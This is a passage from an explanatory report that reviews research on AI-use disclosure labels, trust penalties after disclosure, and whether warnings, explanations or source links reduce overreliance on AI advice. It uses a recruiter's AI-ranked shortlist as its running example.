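Thirty-two people then saw the four designs on two BBC articles, each in two versions. In the mostly human version, ChatGPT had written a headline and made small style edits. In the mostly AI version, it had written the article from the headline alone. Readers could usually tell which version they had, whatever the design.

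The choice of design still shifted their answers. For the mostly human articles, the odds that a reader would give AI a larger share were about 3.5 to 5 times as high with the role timeline as with the other designs. For the mostly AI articles, readers gave humans a larger share with the task timeline than with the text or the chatbot. The sample was small and the articles low-stakes, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But an organisation could make its use of AI look smaller through its choice of design, without stating anything false.

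A role timeline for the shortlist might show a robot icon for reading and ranking, then a person for checking the list and another for writing the note. The manager would see two people and one robot, although the AI handled 200 CVs and the first person opened three. One participant similarly complained that, without the text underneath, the icons suggested an even split. A task timeline would put sparkles on reading, ranking and selection. This shows more precisely where AI was involved, but how much it did appears only in the hover text, which nine of the 32 participants missed.

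Readers found the role timeline clearer than the plain text or the chatbot. They rated the chatbot the most informative but the hardest to understand. They spent about 150 seconds on each chatbot trial, including the questionnaire, and 110 to 116 seconds on trials of the other designs. They ranked the plain text last more often than any other design, and one reader compared it to a legal disclaimer.

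### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

All these schemes leave open how much involvement calls for disclosure in the first place. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, put the question to 727 Americans. Each person read one imaginary situation, as either the reader or the writer of a text, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The texts included cover letters, tutorials and stories. The researchers varied four features of the writing process, setting each one high or low:

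- replaceability, meaning whether the writer could have produced comparable work without AI
- effort, meaning how much work the writer put in
- intentionality, meaning whether the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan
- directness, meaning whether AI text went into the final version with few changes

Directly using AI text multiplied the odds that a reader answered "yes" by about 2.6. The odds fell by 53% when the writer could have managed without AI, and by 71% when the writer had steered it. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference. A notice that an author spent many hours on prompts would therefore do little to change readers' answers.

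Fang and colleagues report that writers' odds of considering disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers'. That figure describes cases where all four features are low, because the statistical model lets the features affect readers and writers differently. Closer steering by the writer lowered the odds for readers and raised them somewhat for writers. If the writer steered the AI closely and the other three features stayed low, the model's coefficients imply almost no gap. The two groups disagree most when the AI took the lead, so a rule that lets writers decide whether to disclose is likely to fail in the cases where readers most want to know.

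The recruiter let the software lead, which favours disclosure, but she put its conclusions in her own words, which weakens the case for disclosure. The study doesn't show how readers would weigh these two factors in hiring, because it covered only writing. It also measured what people consider necessary to disclose, and a disclosure could meet that standard without helping them judge the work.

### Would two people choose the same label?

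A label is useful only if different people would apply it in roughly the same way. The REAL rating and the faceted scheme are still proposals, and neither paper reports a test with readers or with people assigning labels. Projects already use the three-level labels, but the two studies of open-source policies didn't measure whether contributors apply them consistently or reviewers understand them. Hora and colleagues report 90% agreement between two researchers on what the policies require, but not on how to label a contribution.

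An observer might also choose a different label from the person who did the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-analysis task with an AI agent. The participants' statements about delegating often differed from their behavior, and their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. This evidence is indirect, because stating a willingness to delegate is different from labeling finished work.

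Adding facets gives people more chances to disagree. If two people agreed on each of Xexéo's six facets 80% of the time, independently, they would produce the same full code only 26% of the time. Xexéo warns of "false precision" if authors can't reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, and calls for tests of consistency. His two labels for his own article differ only on traceability, which is T2 in one and T3 in the other.

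The REAL definitions have a similar problem, because two people who made identical corrections could honestly report different levels. Correcting grammar with a tool such as Grammarly is Level 1, but asking a chatbot to edit a paragraph lightly for spelling, grammar and clarity is Level 3.

### Share of the text and influence on the conclusion

A percentage seems to avoid these arguments over categories. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) tested such a label on 261 people in Japan. The label gave the percentage of a text that AI had "generated or edited", from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and highlighted those sentences. The texts averaged 20 sentences, so each step represented about two sentences.

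A label that gives the percentage of sentences AI wrote or edited doesn't show how much AI influenced a recommendation. Suppose a 20-sentence note to a hiring manager has one sentence recommending whom to interview. The label would read 5% if AI wrote only that sentence, and 95% if AI only corrected a comma in each of the other 19.

The percentage of AI text can also be misleading about AI's influence. The recruiter's note is 0% AI text, yet software chose nine of the ten people in it. If a colleague read all 200 CVs, picked ten people herself and had a chatbot turn her notes into a report, the report would be 100% AI text even though AI chose none of the candidates. A manager who used these percentages to decide which selection to check would check the wrong one.

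Asking people how much AI influenced them is not a reliable way to describe its involvement. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI suggestions and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the suggestions had become central to the work and replaced some of the writers' own thinking. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A recruiter who can override any name on a ranked list may feel the same way. *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people's claims of authorship differed from their measured contributions.

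Researchers don't yet have an agreed measure of AI's influence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that two well-known studies of writing with AI left open how to quantify its effect on the final text, and proposes measuring several kinds of similarity separately. Such measures could detect AI's ideas in reworded text, but because they compare texts, they could miss AI's influence on a shortlist, which can change completely with little change in wording.

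### Who can check the claim?

In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, almost all the labels were false. AI had written every text, apart from translation and minor corrections by a person, but the researchers chose the percentages on the labels. Participants saw highlighted sentences and could not check them. Readers cannot check self-reported labels either, including the REAL rating, which Goumiri and colleagues acknowledge depends on honest and accurate self-assessment. They also warn against relying on software that claims to detect AI text, because it often wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated, especially when the writer isn't a native English speaker.

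Records made during the work are better evidence because an auditor could, for example, compare the label with the recruitment software's log of which CVs the recruiter opened. Under SHAP, the AI tool records its own part in each contribution, which saves effort but depends on the tool classifying its work correctly. Xexéo's highest level of traceability, T4, requires records that an outsider can verify, such as signed metadata or a copy held by a trusted third party.

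Logs can show that the recruiter opened three CVs, but not what she thought while reading them or whether the ranking was sound. If the decision was bad, full logs only make it easier to find out what went wrong.

### Stating what would have differed without AI

The manager may care less about how much of the work AI did than about whether someone else would have been shortlisted without it. Describing what would have been different without AI answers that question directly. It would also distinguish the recruiter, whose choices came from the software, from her colleague, who made her own choices and used a chatbot only to write them up. Under some laws on automated decisions, it also matters how far software influenced the outcome.

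This differs from the replaceability that Fang and colleagues studied. The software was replaceable because the recruiter could have ranked 200 CVs without AI if she'd had the time, but her ranking might have contained different people.

To find out, the employer could ask a second recruiter to choose ten people from the same 200 applications without seeing any AI output. Suppose her list differs from the original on four names. The employer can't attribute all four to the software, because two recruiters working without AI would also disagree. If such pairs typically differ on three names, the software may account for only one of the four, and one comparison isn't enough to be sure even of that. A reliable estimate would need comparisons across many vacancies, or with several recruiters for the same vacancy.

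The employer also has to say what "without AI" means, because the same shortlist could support different statements about AI's effect. AI may have excluded good candidates whom a recruiter reading every CV would have shortlisted, but it may have included others whom a tired recruiter would have missed by stopping after the first 50 applications.

Testing every vacancy this way would use up the time that the employer bought the software to save. The employer could instead test a sample, or have recruiters record their own choices on a few CVs before they see the ranking. For the other vacancies, it can disclose facts that show where a different result could have come from: "Software chose nine of these ten people. The recruiter replaced one. Nobody opened 197 of the 200 CVs." The manager can understand this without knowing a scale, and she can ask to see some of the unopened CVs.

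## Do people discount work once they learn that AI helped produce it?

A hiring manager who reads "Software chose nine of these ten people" may trust the recruiter less, think less of the shortlist, or interview other people instead. These effects are separate, so a study can find one without the others. Disclosing AI use usually lowers trust in the person who discloses it. The evidence on quality is mixed. In one large experiment, labels had no detectable effect on how much a message changed people's opinions, even when people believed the labels.

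### Thirteen experiments on trust

The best-known evidence of a trust penalty, a fall in trust after someone discloses AI involvement, comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). The paper reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The experiments compared trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. The tasks included writing emails and application letters, designing graphics, and analytical work such as estimating a tax refund. Trust was lower after disclosure in every experiment.

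Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports how far trust fell in three cases. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less.

Softer wording did not remove the penalty. Trust still fell when the researchers said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew that AI was involved. A recruiter who adds "I checked the software's list myself" should still expect to lose some trust.

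The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's AI use, for instance with software that claims to detect AI text. The researchers conclude that disclosing AI use may be the better policy in the end, although anyone who expects never to be found out still has a reason to stay silent.

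The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. How often people used AI themselves made no difference. In *I Use AI at Work*, a summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann call this a kind of hypocrisy, since people criticise others for doing what they do themselves.

### Why trust in the person falls

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone is acting properly for their role. People expect a professor to read essays and a designer to design. Disclosing that AI did part of the job draws attention to a departure from that expectation. Three of the 13 experiments supported this explanation.

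In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to screen applicants and draw up shortlists, a case close to the vacancy with 200 applicants. Seventy-six of them had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Some wrote that it wasn't common practice. Others thought she was "taking the easy route", or found the process cold and insincere.

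Some of these objections are stronger than others. The complaint that AI screening is unusual will weaken as more employers adopt it. But one person objected that the manager was "letting many get screened out before they even get to her", which is a real risk to applicants. That would be a fair criticism of the recruiter who never opened 197 of the 200 CVs.

The researchers then showed 94 people a letter in which a managing director dismissed a warehouse worker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 63% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the disclosure would trust him less than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50% if the disclosure made no difference.

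People who saw the disclosure also rated the director's working practices as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that seeing the practices as unusual leads people to doubt the director's commitment and authenticity. They acknowledge that the experiment can't establish this order, because they randomised only the disclosure. A dismissal letter is also unusually personal, and people may mind AI there more than in a tax estimate. Participants were also judging a stranger, whereas a hiring manager who has worked with the same recruiter for years has plenty of other evidence about her.

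### One line or a full explanation

A fuller account might protect trust even if a brief reassurance doesn't. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this on news readers. Their 3×2×2 design varied the disclosure (none, one line or detailed), the kind of news (politics or lifestyle) and the level of AI involvement (light editing or substantial writing). The one-line version for heavy involvement stated that an article "was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The detailed version listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

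All 40 participants first read four articles with no disclosure. They then read eight more, for which one group saw one-line disclosures and the other saw detailed ones. After each article they could spend a token to see its source, and after each set of four they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that published them.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
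| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Tokens spent on sources, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The lower trust score for detailed disclosures came from the lifestyle articles, while trust in the political articles barely changed. Yet 22 participants said they preferred the detailed version, mostly because it gave them more information. Many of those who preferred the one-line version wanted the option to open a longer explanation.

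Readers checked more sources when they saw either kind of disclosure. Disclosure ought to encourage this, though a publisher might read it as distrust. The increase has other possible explanations. In interviews, participants mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking, and eight said they had spent a token because it was the last article. The session without disclosures always came first, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the tokens.

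A sample of 40 is too small to show much about effects of this size. Prajod and colleagues excluded six people who had missed or skipped a disclosure, which left 34. The published percentages imply that 16 of them saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones. When the detailed version described heavy AI involvement, four of the 18 (22%) would subscribe. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 45%, so the true rate could be close to the rate without disclosure or far below it.

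The detailed version was also longer and more corporate in tone than the short one, and it listed the jobs the AI had done. Readers may have disliked any of these, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What happened in newsrooms

A larger project found that detail helped. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes its work with the journalism researcher Benjamin Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms added disclosures to real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. After seeing the disclosure, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely.

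Those figures come from people who chose to fill in a survey about AI and who probably had stronger feelings about it than most readers. They also judged their own change of mind, with no comparison group. Trusting News and Toff therefore ran two controlled experiments with broader samples of Americans, in which some people read a story with a disclosure and others read the same story without one.

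Trust fell less there. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents made the news organisation seem slightly less trustworthy, and the effect was statistically significant. Disclosures about drafting or summarising a story also lowered average trust, but by amounts that could have been due to chance, and a disclosure about translation made almost no difference. It would be strange if readers minded AI transcription more than AI drafting, so the differences between these uses may be mostly noise.

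One of the experiments varied how much detail the label gave. The shortest version disclosed only that AI was used. Longer versions added how it was used, then that a person had reviewed the work, then why AI was used. Confidence in the organisation rose with each addition, but it was still highest when there was no label or when the label said that no AI was used.

The Trusting News result contradicts Prajod and colleagues on whether a more detailed disclosure helps, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say which is right. Trusting News measured confidence in a news organisation, while the significant fall that Prajod and colleagues found was in trust in individual lifestyle articles. Neither study gives an organisation much reason to expect that disclosing AI use will earn it more trust than saying nothing.

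A disclosure can also leave trust intact because people miss it. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80% noticed labels at the bottom or side of the page, but only 44% noticed labels that appeared when they hovered over an icon. An employer that compared labels only by how much trust they preserved might choose the one that fewest people read. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* advises newsrooms to disclose anyway, partly because about 94% of people in the organisation's earlier research wanted them to.

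### Actual, believed and disclosed authorship

When people rate AI-labelled work lower, they may be reacting to the label or to something in the work. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, separated the two using the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, produce two more versions of each abstract, one written from the full paper and one edited from the original.

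The 69 readers all had relevant expertise. About half knew who had written each abstract, and the others had to guess. They rated trust on a scale from −2 to +2:

| | Human-written | AI-edited | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers knew the authorship | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Readers did not know | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Same readers, grouped by what they guessed | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The second row shows the effect of actual authorship. Without labels, AI-written abstracts did no worse than human ones, and readers who compared all three versions showed no significant preference. The third row shows the effect of what readers believed about authorship, and trust did not vary significantly there either. Readers did rate abstracts they believed were human-written as more engaging and concise, but they may have concluded that a person wrote an abstract because they found it engaging.

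Their guesses were right for 35 of 98 abstracts, or 36%, barely better than the 33% expected by chance. They mistook 20 of the 33 AI-written abstracts for human work. They guessed "AI-written" only ten times, so the last figure in the table is based on ten ratings.

Readers who knew the authorship trusted the human-written and AI-edited versions more than other readers did, and trusted the AI-written ones about as much. More than half of those who knew chose the AI-edited version as their favourite. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that transparency itself builds trust, but they compared two small groups of different people. The readers' written answers suggest a more practical benefit of labels. Readers without labels put effort into looking for signs of AI, and one blamed a language model for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a person had written. Readers with labels paid more attention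 to whether the abstract gave any numbers.

All of these readers used language models, which may be why AI editing did not bother them. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also found no significant effect when AI had altered posts without disclosure. The same paper cites a 2019 experiment in which labelling human-written text as AI-assisted lowered trust. Actual AI involvement can even increase trust, because AI may add unverified material that makes a post more credible.

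A label's effect also depends on what people assumed before they saw it. A University of Michigan researcher describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology. Most people who saw no label didn't consider that AI might have written the messages, and labeling them as AI-generated lowered readers' opinion of the sender. The readers of research abstracts, by contrast, suspected some AI help in all of them, so they learned less from a label.

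### Labels and persuasion

A fall in trust matters less if people keep using the work as before. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with political arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The 1,601 American participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, then rated their support again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

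The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed the label, yet their opinions moved about as much as those of people who saw no label, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

A small effect remains possible. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to +1.96 points, so the label could have reduced the message's effect by up to about 18% without the study detecting it. Among people who believed their label, those in the AI group moved 1.8 points less than those who thought a human expert had written the message, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

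The experiment also described both the AI and the human as experts. People might have discounted the work more if the label had read "written by a chatbot" instead of crediting "an expert AI model". Few people had firm views on the policies used in the experiment.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, especially in comparison with a human expert's. In another, people thought the source of some advice was less competent once they knew it was AI, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. Measuring only trust in the source would have wrongly suggested that disclosure made people value the advice less.

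Disclosure can also change behaviour outside such surveys. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which AI disclosures in advertisements reduced the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. Viewers took AI as a sign of low effort and assumed the product was poor too. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages stayed persuasive when labeled as AI-written because they relied on evidence and logic, which readers could assess regardless of who wrote them. An advertisement offers less to assess, as does a ranked list of applicants, which gives the manager an order but no reasons. If that explanation is right, an AI label should affect a shortlist without reasons more than one with them, but the experiment did not test this.

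### Signs that the penalty may be shrinking

Schilke and Reimann's theory implies that the penalty should fade as AI use becomes routine, because in their account it starts with a sense that AI use is unusual. This should hold even for people who would object to AI if they stopped to think about it. This is a prediction, and their own finding that frequent AI users penalise others just as much is evidence against a quick change.

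Studies of fiction have produced different results, which makes a trend hard to detect. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. People consistently thought less of creative writing when they learned of AI involvement, and the researchers' attempts to reduce the bias mostly failed. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two very short stories, labelled as human-written, AI-written or with no author. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story.

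With about 85 people in each group, an experiment like this has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.4 standard deviations or more, close to the effect in the dismissal-letter study. It could easily have missed a smaller penalty, so the result doesn't establish that readers had got used to AI in the meantime. Todasco and Cesare also found that people with positive attitudes to AI were more willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories, so an average near zero can include people who mark AI work down and others who mark it up.

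Younger people don't necessarily mind AI involvement less than older people do. In the Trusting News survey, 31% of respondents under 35 said a disclosure made them much less likely to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over. This was despite the younger group using AI more, and in the whole sample, people who used AI at least weekly reacted more positively than others did.

Schilke and Reimann pooled their own experiments in a meta-analysis, but that isn't an independent check. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarises a broader meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In its more recent studies, people found AI-generated text more accurate and credible. That meta-analysis deals with misinformation, however, and AI text may have become more convincing without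 people becoming more tolerant of work labelled as AI-generated. The clearest test would be to repeat one of the 2025 experiments every year with the same wording.

Software may increasingly read these disclosures in place of people. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changing only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Ratings did not differ significantly when that section reported AI help with writing, code or research. There was some evidence of lower ratings when it credited an AI agent with the research or named AI as the author. The study is preliminary and tested only one wording for each level of use, but it raises the possibility that recruitment software could also mark down applicants who disclose that they used AI.

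### When a discount is an error

Marking work down because of an AI label isn't necessarily a mistake, even though both groups in most of these experiments judged the same work. A client usually can't see whether someone checked the figures or read the CVs, and AI involvement may be relevant evidence about that. The discount is an error if it is larger than the evidence supports, or if the evidence supports a higher rating instead.

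A disclosure that AI was used doesn't show whether the work is more or less reliable as a result. Suppose an employer audits its shortlists and finds that a recruiter overlooks a clearly stronger applicant on 10% of them when working alone and on 20% when using software. A hiring manager who learns that software was used should double her estimate of that risk, which may be a reason to look at some rejected CVs but not to discard the shortlist. If the rates were reversed, the same disclosure should make her more confident in the shortlist.

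The manager could also wrongly assume that recruiters who disclose nothing used no AI. If 60 out of 100 recruiters use AI and only 20 of them disclose it, the 80 who say nothing include 40 who used it. By marking down only the 20 who disclosed, she would penalise recruiters more for disclosing AI use than for using AI.

It is sometimes reasonable to discount good work because AI helped produce it. An employer may read a cover letter to judge how well the applicant writes, and an AI-drafted letter is weaker evidence of that, however polished it is. Students may feel that a professor owes them a personal reading of their essays, even if the AI's grades are accurate. In both cases, people expected something from the author besides a correct result. But a client who asks for an estimate of a tax refund mainly wants the right number, so rejecting an accurate estimate because AI produced it is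 underreliance.

### The cost of rejecting better advice

In medicine, discounting AI's work could lead to many more wrong diagnoses. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both could ask questions and order tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

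Suppose a physician sees 100 of the very hard cases and receives the AI's diagnosis for each. At those rates, she would be right 83 times if she always accepted it and 36 times if she always preferred her own. Now suppose a label saying that the diagnosis came from AI makes her a little warier, so that she overrules it in 30 cases without being able to tell where it is wrong. She would be right about 69 times:

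0.7 × 83 + 0.3 × 36 = 58.1 + 10.8 = 68.9

Her caution would lose 14 correct diagnoses. If she overruled the AI only in the 17 cases where it was wrong, she would lose none, and would gain one whenever her own answer was right. It is unknown whether a label would make physicians overrule the AI this often, because the experiments on the trust penalty measured how much people trusted someone, not how often they rejected a correct diagnosis.

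The size of the gap also depends on the conditions of the test. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that an earlier version of the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 physicians in that test scored 19.9%, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack pointed out in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials and scored 36%, although other differences between the tests may have contributed to the higher score.

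Even with reference materials, a simulation leaves out much of a physician's work. The very hard cases come from a journal that publishes instructive ones, and most patients have more ordinary conditions. A generalist stuck on such a case would normally consult a specialist. Simulated patients also don't forget symptoms, refuse tests or suffer from unnecessary treatment. A hospital would need to know how often its physicians and the AI disagreed about its own patients, and who was right, before it treated the physicians' scepticism as a mistake.

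## Do warnings, explanations and source links stop people from relying on AI too much?

A recruiter who uses AI ranking software already knows that AI produced the list. To help her follow its good recommendations and reject its bad ones, her employer could add warnings, explanations, links to sources, or feedback on how often earlier recommendations were right. In experiments, these measures often change how much people rely on AI, but fewer of them help people tell good advice from bad.

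### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people adjust to an adviser's record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again.

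The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Most participants weren't told outright that the adviser was an AI, but 94% of those who had an AI adviser in the fourth experiment worked it out.

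In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had been right on the previous four, compared with 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Given how unsure people were, about 40% would have switched by chance. Feedback therefore made people more careful, but most still followed the adviser after four wrong answers.

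In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the adviser's record made almost no difference. Of 128 students, 90% switched after the adviser gave four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

In the third experiment, 420 students received feedback or no feedback at random. This time the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

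| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the differences between the two columns are small enough that they could be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to ignore a bad adviser and follow a good one, but two-thirds of them then followed the good one's first wrong advice. A record of past accuracy helps people choose between advisers, but it doesn't help them identify which advice is wrong.

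The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers were other participants, who wrote much shorter messages and sometimes defended true answers with invented facts, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a human expert.

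Jones and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on AI starts high and falls when they see it make mistakes. They find only limited evidence that reliance grows when the AI has a good record.

People who were more confident were somewhat less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A statistical model of the four experiments combined predicts that 82% of people who are right but only 50% confident will switch to a wrong answer, compared with 60% of those who are right and 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

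Low trust didn't stop many students from following bad advice. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its advice on the last question. Every student had also read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Without a group that didn't see the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it didn't prevent overreliance.

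These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary AI mistakes mislead people, since the model was set up to persuade participants and they earned nothing for being right. The finding about feedback is more worrying for hiring, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could still give the recruiter feedback on things that can be checked, such as how often the software misread a job title last month. That would help her judge the summaries, but it would be little help in judging the rankings.

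### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

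One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third saw advice with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its conclusion, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer on the logic questions when their own first answer had been different:

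| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Missing answer | 58% | 37% |

People followed wrong advice less often in all three groups, although the drop for the disclaimer was only borderline significant. With highlighted words or a missing answer, they also followed correct advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance.

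If the percentages in the table are accurate, whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose 100 pieces of advice conflict with a person's first answer. If 50 are right, someone who sees plain advice correctly follows or rejects it 55 times, and someone who sees highlighted words does so 57 times, so highlighting helps slightly. If 80 are right, the figures are 62 and 54, so highlighting does harm.

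An intervention that discourages people equally from following good and bad advice can't improve their judgment. Leaving out the answer has this problem because it adds the same work whether the advice is right or wrong. In the jar task, participants had to finish the model's calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards the model's estimate fell from 91% to 67% when the estimate would have helped them, and from 85% to 57% when it wouldn't have.

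Highlighting low-probability words fails for a different reason. A low probability means that the model could easily have written a different word, perhaps only a synonym. The model can also assign a high probability to a false number. Readers would need to understand this to use the highlighting well, but the participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the words.

The disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the first column of the table by the second, and the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62. They suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting the advice. But this is weak evidence for putting disclaimers on everything. It was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons of that ratio, it came from two logic questions, and it did not appear in the jar task. Each person also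 saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas a recruiter might see it 200 times in an afternoon and stop reading it.

Many participants couldn't tell when they had wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after these mistakes than after correct choices. Their accuracy rose from 36% to 46% with the AI's help, but it would have reached 62% if they had always gone with the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

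### Warnings that name a weakness

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI to complete tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one study, medical students working on diagnoses took as much advice from ChatGPT with the standard warning that it can make mistakes as without it.

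Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that a warning has to influence: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on the result. A general warning addresses only the first step, and it applies equally to every answer. In another study in the review, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of the false claims they had read.

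Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. They helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, though the review stresses that there is little evidence so far. In the hiring example, the employer could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "This software often counts a career break as missing experience", so the recruiter would know which CVs to open. The employer would first have to test the software to find out what it gets wrong, which is more work than writing a disclaimer.

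### Explanations and source links

An explanation seems to offer a way of checking advice, because a reader can look for flaws in it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people use explanations this way. They gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no style questions of fact with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

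| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

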